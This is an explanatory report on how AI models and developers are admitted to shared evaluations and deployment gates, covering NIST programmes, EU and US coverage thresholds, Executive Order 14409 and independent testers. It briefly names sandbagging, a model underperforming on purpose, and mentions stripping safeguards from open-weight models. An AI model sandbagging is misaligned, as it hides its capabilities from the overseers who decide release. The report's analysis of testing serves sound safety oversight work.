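# Criteria for admitting AI systems and developers to shared evaluations and deployment gates

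## What shared evaluations and deployment gates decide

Admission criteria are the conditions that an AI model, its developer or an outside organisation must meet before it can enter a test programme or move to the next stage of release. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because some can now find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. Governments test such models by agreement with the companies that build them. The companies also run their own tests, and based on the results they sometimes hold a model back or give it to a few chosen customers first.

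### Evaluations, shared evaluations and gates

A model evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure something about it. This follows the usage in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the Network and work on common methods. A single question or problem is a test item, and a single attempt at it is a trial. Testers often give a model several trials on each item. One such evaluation is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI. Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

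Many evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Safeguard tests look for ways around the developer's protections, and uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with other resources, such as an internet search. A model can score high on one kind of evaluation and low on another. For example, it may be able to write an attack on a computer network but refuse almost every request to do so.

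A shared evaluation is a test programme that one body runs for models from several developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, launched one in July 2026 and describes it in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). NIST keeps the test data hidden so that developers cannot train models on it, and scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. NIST says the first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme is still small and opened with results from a single model.

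An evaluation is shared only if it compares developers' systems on the same tasks, so outside testing alone is not enough. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. The evaluators may learn more this way than any common test could show, but they are studying one company, so nobody can compare their findings with a rival's score on the same tasks.

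A deployment gate is a decision point at which a model may move to wider use only if it meets stated conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains one, a commitment not to deploy very capable models until the company has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the framework's two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open unprecedented new ones. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The finding raised the level of protection that OpenAI had to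 have in place but did not rule out a release.

### Four decisions under one word

Saying a model "got in" can mean any of four decisions. Different people make these decisions, and each requires different evidence.

Coverage rules determine whether a developer *must* submit a model to testing. A legislature or agency sets these rules by defining which models fall under a duty. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service treated a federal duty to test before release as an open question for Congress and pointed to one bill that would create such a duty for certain models.

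Whether a developer may join a voluntary programme depends on the body that runs it. NIST's new programme is open to anyone who can abide by its participation agreement and rules, and NIST tests the models in order of arrival, as capacity allows. A separate NIST centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works through agreements with individual companies. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Admission to either programme means only that a developer's model will be tested, and is not a mark of quality.

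A deployment gate decides whether a developer may *release* a tested model. OpenAI makes this decision itself, under rules it wrote. The US government has no general licensing system for releases, and the White House expressly declined to authorise one in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials can still affect a release by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

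The remaining decision is which outside organisations may use a model early. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in its access tier for authorised security work, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. For this kind of release, the developer has to examine the customer as well as the model. A software maker may need a few months with a model that is too dangerous for general release so that it can repair its products, so it can be right to refuse public release and still give trusted partners early access.

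The decisions are hard to keep separate in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warned that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier in the US order, though voluntary, could become "de facto compliance expectations". The second decision would then have become the first without a legislative vote. The Congressional Research Service raised nearly the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Both problems cannot be severe at once, because the more strongly developers feel bound to join, the fewer will stay out. In the summer of 2026, it was too early to know which problem would be greater.

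### When a high score counts against release

Success on a quality test, such as reading genomics images accurately, is a reason to release a model. So is success on a safety test that checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists users who try to get around its safeguards.

On a dangerous-capability test, a model's success counts against releasing it. The testers want to know whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a chemical weapon, and each task it completes is evidence that it could. NIST notes that developers often give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. The score then describes that version rather than the product customers will get, so after a high score the next question is usually whether the safeguards on the finished product are good enough.

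DualChem shows how the same score can count for or against a model. Its questions cover dual-use chemistry, which has both legitimate and harmful purposes. Scale found that models were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%. A laboratory choosing an assistant would prefer the model at 67%, but an official worried about what a novice could make with its help might well prefer one at 50%. Scale also checked whether models answered at all, and FedScoop reports that they mostly did, even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use. Accuracy here measures capability, but answering a question that the model should have refused is a weakness in its safeguards, which a gate based only on accuracy would miss.

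### False clearance and false block

A gate can fail by clearing a model that does not meet the requirement (a false clearance) or by blocking one that does (a false block). Both terms refer to the requirement as written. If a model meets every stated condition and someone still does serious harm with it, the conditions were badly written, but the gate applied them correctly.

Much of the harm from a false clearance falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker has shut down. The developer also has to make repairs and loses trust, though usually later and only if someone traces the harm to the model. A false block first hurts the developer, which loses sales and time that rivals can use. It also hurts the people who would have put the model to good use.

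In cybersecurity, those people include defenders. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and CNA reports that Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Security teams elsewhere would lose this kind of help if a gate wrongly held such a model back. But OpenAI also says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Criminals could use that same ability if a gate wrongly cleared the model. The counts are OpenAI's own, and it has a product to sell, but they give an idea of the harm either mistake could do.

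With a given test, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. For example, if it lowers the number of successes at which a dangerous-capability gate closes, the gate will stop more models that are too dangerous, but also more that are not. The International Network describes the same trade-off in hiring software, where a firm may care most about not missing strong candidates or about screening out weak ones. A better test can reduce both errors.

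The effect of a testing flaw depends on whether a high score counts for or against the model. Scores rise when test questions have leaked into a model's training data or when the model finds the answers online during the test. This makes a false clearance more likely on a quality test and a false block more likely on a dangerous-capability test. Scores fall when testers put too little effort (prompts, tools, training, time) into elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A quality test then undersells a good model, which is mostly the developer's problem, but a dangerous-capability test passes a model that should have been stopped at the gate. The developer has no commercial reason to correct that error because it hoped for a low score. OpenAI also lists sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms, among its research concerns.

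### Why a score is an estimate

Even a test with none of these faults gives a score that depends partly on chance. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one trial and fail it on the next. The score also depends on which tasks the testers picked, because another set that was equally fair and equally hard overall would have suited the model a little better or a little worse.

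NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The paper compares 22 frontier models and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without a detectable significant difference in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant measure for a deployment gate, because an attacker will not keep to the tasks in the test.

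NIST also found that models can have similar average scores on two tasks but behave quite differently on them. A group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on a task that asked whether logical statements were valid. Their results on the table problems were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question than on the logic problems, but varied more from question to question. Repeating the same questions would therefore do more to steady the logic score, while writing new questions would be a better way to steady the table score.

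For these reasons the International Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty along with the result, for instance as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes, so if the testers used weak prompts throughout, the whole range will be too low.

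### Four successes in ten runs

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised to hold back any model that breaks into a simulated company network, without human help, in at least 5 of 10 runs. Its new model does so in 4. Strictly applied, the rule lets the developer deploy the model, though one more successful run would have blocked it.

The rule is presumably meant to stop models that would succeed about half the time or more over many attempts. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that long-run rate. If the runs are independent, a model with a true rate of 50% scores exactly 4 out of 10 about one time in five, and so does one with a true rate of 30%. A score of 4 therefore fits a model that the developer should hold back and one that it could reasonably release about equally well.

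There are other reasons to doubt the score. The developer may have used the same simulated network in all ten runs, and the model might do better or worse on another. The testers may also have stopped each run after an hour, when a real attacker would have let the model continue all night. If the developer releases the model and the true rate is 50%, that is a false clearance, and the owners of real networks will bear most of the harm. Waiting when the true rate is 30% is a false block, which loses the developer sales and leaves security teams without a tool they could have used. The developer has kept its promise either way, but it cannot tell from these ten runs alone which mistake it is closer to making.

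## Which models and developers are covered

The promise in that example applied to a model that its developer had already decided to test. A law or government programme first needs a rule for which models count. The rules in the EU and the US depend on the amount of computing used to train the model, its developer's revenue, or the model's score on a test of dangerous skills. In the EU, the developer of a covered model must evaluate it and manage its risks. Three US states require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, while a federal order invites developers to let the government examine a model before release.

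### Training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 of these operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the extra duties for developers of such models, which include model evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents.

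Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Freshfields points out that the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on what the model can do. If a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations on a training run that goes badly, and the model ends up far behind the leading models, the presumption still applies, but poor benchmark results would give the developer a reasonable case. It would have a much weaker case if the model matched the leading models but had few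 customers. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the extra duties still apply.

A model below the threshold can still come under these duties in two ways. Its developer must notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities as measured by suitable tools and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, it must consider a list of criteria that begins, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data and the compute. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

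### Compute and revenue in US state law

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the previous federal threshold used the same number, as does the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls a model above the threshold a "frontier model". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 2 × 10^25 in later training is therefore above the threshold.

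In all three states, a company must be a "frontier developer" to be covered, whatever its revenue, meaning it has trained a frontier model or begun to. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a bill that rewrote the state's original law, has the same two tiers, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

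Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest. None of the three laws makes release depend on a government test.

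The table applies the EU and state rules to four hypothetical developers.

| Training compute and yearly revenue | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26; $3 billion | Presumption of systemic risk | Large frontier developer, full duties |
| 2 × 10^26; $40 million | Presumption of systemic risk | Frontier developer, basic duties |
| 4 × 10^25; $3 billion | Presumption of systemic risk | Outside the law |
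| 4 × 10^24; $8 million | Inside only through high-impact capabilities or designation | Outside the law |

The second developer could be a start-up funded by investors. Its model might be as dangerous as the first developer's, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. New York's original law might have treated it differently, because that version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models (DLA Piper, 2025). The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's bill had also been narrowed in the legislature, where lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold, according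 to a California State Assembly analysis.

Because the laws' thresholds are based on the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $5 billion keeps its lighter duties until the following January. A small laboratory that belongs to a large group doesn't get these lighter duties, because the group's revenue counts too. New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

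The revenue threshold is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an audit. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and an audit that is a minor expense for a large company could take up much of a start-up's budget. But revenue is a poor guide to which models need testing, because a model's abilities don't depend on how well it sells.

### Measured capability in Executive Order 14409

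Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers models based on how good they are at cyber operations and sets no compute or revenue threshold. The White House gave three officials 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA).

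The order first required a classified benchmarking process to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, with the assessments to be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It also required a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but it neither gives a number for that threshold nor describes it. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage.

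The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase comes right after the instruction to set the threshold, so it could refer to setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both. The National Law Review reads it as the power to decide whether a particular model meets the threshold.

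A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. Asking before setting a release date lets the developer allow time for a review. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Designation can also widen access to a model, because another part of the order directs officials to make it easier, where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get covered models for their defence.

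Under the last clause of section 3, the order does not authorise licensing, mandatory preclearance or permits. Designation therefore doesn't stop a release, and a developer that never asks has broken no rule in the order. The clause applies only to that section, so it doesn't change any other legal powers. For example, an export control order suspended Anthropic's models for nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

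The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Semafor relayed a Politico report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. If that's right, officials would consider a model's place in the market before its abilities. The government has said it won't publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether the report is accurate.

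### Is compute a screen or a definition?

De Mooy argues that compute "is a screen, not a definition of risk", meaning that officials can use it to decide which models to look at but not to determine which ones are dangerous. De Mooy assumes that coverage rules exist to find models that could do serious harm. On that assumption, compute is useful only as far as it tracks what models can do, and De Mooy gives three reasons why it may not.

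A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models as training methods improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed halves every year. A model that takes slightly more than 10^26 operations today would take about a quarter of that in two years, and the state laws would no longer cover it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that the threshold should change over time to reflect algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and that benchmarks of capability should supplement it.

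Much of the political pressure in Europe, however, has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The state threshold may face the same pressure. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

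A compute threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models should rise as the leading developers use more compute. The EU and California both lean towards the second aim. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions still match the frontier. A threshold that follows the frontier will eventually exclude models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier, and by then many more developers will be able to build them.

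De Mooy's next reason is that a small amount of later training can change what a model can do. The state laws count later training toward a model's total computing power, but this helps little if a run that adds 1% to the total makes the model much better at hacking. The laws also mostly don't cover companies that adapt someone else's model. California defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so on a natural reading a company that only fine-tunes another's frontier model isn't a frontier developer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly, fine-tuning a model covered by that bill with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created another covered model.

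The remaining reason is that a developer can plan a training run to stay below the threshold. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would probably make the model only slightly less capable. The state laws count all the training on a model, so a developer can't avoid them by splitting one big run into stages. In the EU, the Commission can bring in a model that falls just short of the threshold, but the state laws give no official that power. Staying below the threshold puts a developer at a greater disadvantage once competitors are training with many times as much compute.

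The usual reply is that compute is known in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains the EU rule on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers have to allocate the compute beforehand. A company can therefore tell before it starts a run whether the law will apply, and can hire staff and plan evaluations in time. Compute is also fairly hard to dispute. The EU accepts estimates, which may be somewhat inaccurate, but the error matters only for runs near the threshold, and an auditor could check the estimate against records of which chips ran and for how long. A developer can contest a benchmark score on many more grounds, including the choice of tasks, the prompts and the tools. SB 53's yearly review must likewise consider whether developers can know early on that they are covered, how simple the rule is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

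De Mooy accepts much of this, and the reply defends compute well as a screen, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold. The state laws have no other way to catch those models, so in practice they use compute as a definition. The EU's rebuttals and designations bring it closer to a true screen, but the Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to develop the alternatives. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritised a review of the compute threshold for the year and postponed work on systemic-risk criteria. For now, coverage in the EU probably depends mostly on compute too.

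### When a test decides who is tested

Capability criteria get closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to measure the capability first. That means waiting until there is a model to test, choosing the tasks and tools, and running the tests. The weaknesses of testing then affect the decision about whether to test the model more thoroughly.

Suppose officials used the earlier rule of 5 successes in 10 runs to decide coverage. A model that would succeed half the time in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring 4 or less and not being covered. Other evidence might reveal the mistake at a deployment gate, but when the score decides coverage, a low one may mean that nobody examines the model further.

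Officials could reduce this risk by setting the threshold for coverage lower than the threshold for release. If 3 successes were enough, the same model would be missed only about 5% of the time. More weak models would also be covered. A model with a true success rate of 20% would be covered about a third of the time, compared with 3% under the stricter rule. That seems a fair trade, since a developer covered by mistake has to do some extra testing, while a mistake at the gate can block its release.

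Officials may also never see a model if the scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to come forward, and a developer that has never tested its model for hacking ability may not know that it should.

### A small developer with a strong cyber model

The last developer in the table could be a security company with 25 employees and $8 million in yearly revenue. It downloads a model that another company trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and released for anyone to use. It then uses another 10^23 operations for reinforcement learning, rewarding the model each time it breaks into a practice network. The finished model breaks into the simulated company network in 8 of 10 runs.

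California, New York and Illinois require nothing of this company. Its model has used about one twenty-fourth of the compute needed to qualify as a frontier model, so the company would not be covered even with $8 billion in revenue. The model might not count as a "foundation model" either, because the definition requires that a model be designed for "generality of output" and this one is designed for hacking.

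In the EU, the total training compute is less than half the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the finished model is still general-purpose and does have such capabilities, the company would have to notify the Commission. But the company might not know how the Commission would judge that, and it has little reason to volunteer. The Commission could designate the model if it heard about it, though a model this small would not stand out for its parameter count or compute.

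Executive Order 14409 fits best because its criterion is the skill that makes the model dangerous. If the NSA's classified benchmark resembles the simulated network, the model could well exceed the threshold. The company would still have to ask for an assessment, and if Politico's report is right, officials may not be interested in a low-cost product. If the company doesn't ask, it can sell the model the next day without any outside test.

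Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring any developer, whatever its compute or revenue, to notify the authorities if its own tests show cyber ability above a published level. This rule could burden thousands of small companies that would have to run tests just to find out whether it applied to them. Lawmakers could limit it to developers that train models specifically to break into systems, since these companies already measure how often their models succeed.

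California's legislature foresaw the problem, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. But its task is to keep those definitions aimed at frontier models and well-resourced developers, so the review is unlikely to extend the law to a company like this one.

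## How developers enter shared evaluation programmes

The security company in that example could still volunteer its model for testing, but would struggle to find a suitable programme. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is open to it but so far tests only image analysis. The US centre CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test hacking ability, but both rely on arrangements with major developers.

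### Agreements with CAISSI

OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US centre since 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST said the new versions reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

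Under the agreements, the government can evaluate a model before and after its public release. Testing can take place in classified environments, which matters when the tasks themselves would reveal government secrets. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, gives regular feedback.

NIST did not say in its announcement how a company becomes a partner. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five partners as every major US frontier laboratory, although that leaves out Meta. All five are well-funded and build models at or near the frontier. The criterion is probably some mix of how risky a company's models are and how ready it is to support testing, but that is a guess from the list of partners.

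The total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret. NIST gave it on the day it announced the three new agreements, so it is very unlikely to include work done under them. NIST also did not break the total down by developer, so readers cannot tell how many companies it covers or how many of the tests were of successive versions of the same model.

Tom's Hardware noted in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that bills to give it one had not passed. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had brought the centre's staff into an informal reporting arrangement. Critics worry that politics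 could now influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The end of publication is already a loss for developers that joined partly to show the public an independent result.

A dispute with the government does not seem to exclude a company from testing. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had a renegotiated testing agreement by May. The centre's staff may be less protected from such disputes. A former Anthropic researcher lost the director's job after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to the company.

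### Washington first, then London

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, usually before release. Developers take part voluntarily.

In September 2026 that access became uncertain. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the institute was not among them. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the US. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

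Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let US agencies test new models before sharing them with the institute. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

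The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report on the change. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access.

The accounts differ on how binding the policy was. Reuters wrote of a request, while *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, described a policy that "required White House approval first". Anthropic may have treated even a request as binding, because the government had already suspended its models once that year under an export control order.

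There is a reasonable case for testing at home first, because if a new model can break into American hospitals or power companies, the government will want time to fix the weaknesses before more people have the model. But this order leaves less time for later testers. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its planned release and US agencies take 30 days, the longest period of government access that Executive Order 14409 allows. The UK institute would then have 12 days, enough to run its standard tests but with little chance to investigate unexpected results. The rule would also make the institute wait for a US centre with about one-eighth of its budget.

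Testing in parallel would avoid most of this problem. Two teams with different tasks and prompts are likely to find different weaknesses, and the developer would have more time to fix them. One more organisation would have access to the model for a few more weeks, but that extra risk seems small when the organisation belongs to a close ally and has tested frontier models for years.

If two reports are right, one official could affect both how quickly the US finishes its tests and whether anyone else must wait for them. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked companies to make the UK wait.

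The UK also has no guarantee that the new arrangement will last. Narayan told Bloomberg that he was very confident the institute could test the latest generation of models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was.

### Open entry at NIST

AITE has much clearer entry rules. NIST's *FAQs* say that anyone may submit a model that meets the evaluation criteria and works with the programme's API, the software connection that sends test items to the model and returns its answers. Entrants do not have to show that their models are dangerous or widely used.

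In return, the entrant gives up the choice of whether to make its score public after seeing it. NIST posts the scores of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations that submitted them, according to its *AITE Overview*. NIST gives the model itself more protection by handling submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

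NIST takes requests to add models, but it plans to accept only a "very limited number" in the first of four phases, and large numbers only from the third (NIST, 2026). The programme launched with one example model, an open-source system from autumn 2025. In the early phases, NIST will also select which supplied test datasets to use, based on how easily it can add them and how much impact they are likely to have.

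The choice of datasets limits which models can enter. All three current tests combine text with images, so a text-only model can't take any of them. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. A high AITE score would be useful to a laboratory that works with quantum devices, but an official could learn almost nothing from it about whether the model can attack a power company.

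NIST's rules for a sister programme, NIST GenAI, show what an evaluator may require of entrants after admission. Participants must have the right to use the algorithm they submit, and they may not examine the test data by hand or train on it. NIST may rank them publicly, but they may not use their rankings in advertising. They must also make at least one valid submission and send someone to a workshop to explain their methods. The workshop requirement would be a minor burden for a large company, but it could deter a student or a volunteer project on another continent.

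### Independent evaluators

Private organisations handle money and secrecy differently. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents complete long tasks, has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Epoch AI, a research group, built its FrontierMath test of advanced mathematics with funding from OpenAI. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions. This access gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals, whether or not OpenAI used it.

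Keeping questions secret is difficult even when no developer has paid for them. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on visual puzzles, keeps some unpublished, but it has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. LMArena has no fixed set of questions to leak, because visitors write their own and vote between two unlabelled answers. Its ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask and like, and few of them will be qualified to judge advice on chemical weapons.

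Under OpenAI's November agreement with four independent evaluators, the company decides which evaluators to admit, the reverse of the usual arrangement. An embedded evaluator might learn, for example, that staff are already using a more capable version internally, or that the developer trained away an early version's bad behaviour just before outside testing.

Because the company picks its own examiners, it could choose a friendly evaluator or decline to renew the access of one that found too much. A fixed term would help, as would an agreement that the evaluator may publish its main conclusions without the company's approval. Deep access is also expensive for the company, which has to provide secure equipment and staff who can answer questions. A company with 25 employees might be able to host a two-week visit but not a permanent team.

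### Whom each condition excludes

The existing programmes suggest seven conditions that an evaluator could set for entry. Each has a sensible purpose, and each keeps some entrants out.

| Condition | Purpose | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Saves testers' time for models that could do serious harm | Weak models, and dangerous ones that nobody has noticed |
| Readiness | Makes the result apply to the model that people will use | Models still in training, and developers without the engineers to connect them to the test |
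| Security of test material | Keeps questions out of training data | Developers that will run the model only on their own computers |
| Depth of access | Shows what the model can do without its safeguards | Companies protecting trade secrets, and those that rent a model from someone else |
| Consent to publication | Lets outsiders check and compare results | Developers of secret models or those that expect a poor score |
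| Conduct | Keeps the comparison fair | Developers that have trained on the test or misused earlier results |
| Ability to pay | Covers the evaluator's costs | Start-ups, university groups and volunteer projects |

Evaluators find it hard to get both deep access and consent to publish, because developers will show them more if the findings stay private. CAISSI receives unreleased models with reduced safeguards and has stopped publishing. AITE publishes every score but asks only for a model that can answer its test items. For a deployment gate, deep access usually matters more than publication, since a public score for the wrong version of a model could mislead everyone. An evaluator can still publish the model's name, the date and the types of test without helping an attacker.

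Keeping test questions secret requires one side to trust the other. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer could record the hidden questions. If the model runs on the evaluator's computers, a thief might steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A government laboratory can reassure both sides better than most start-ups can, which is a good argument for public testing centres.

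A fee is probably the worst of the seven conditions of entry. It excludes developers for a reason that has nothing to do with their models, and it makes the evaluator depend on the companies whose models it tests. A common fund would be better, with larger developers paying more and no developer choosing who gets the money.

### Testing without the developer's consent

None of these conditions binds the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's weights. The evaluator can run the model on its own computers and keep the questions secret. It can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, as a criminal might. In these respects, an open-weight model from an uncooperative developer can be easier to examine than a closed model from a cooperative one.

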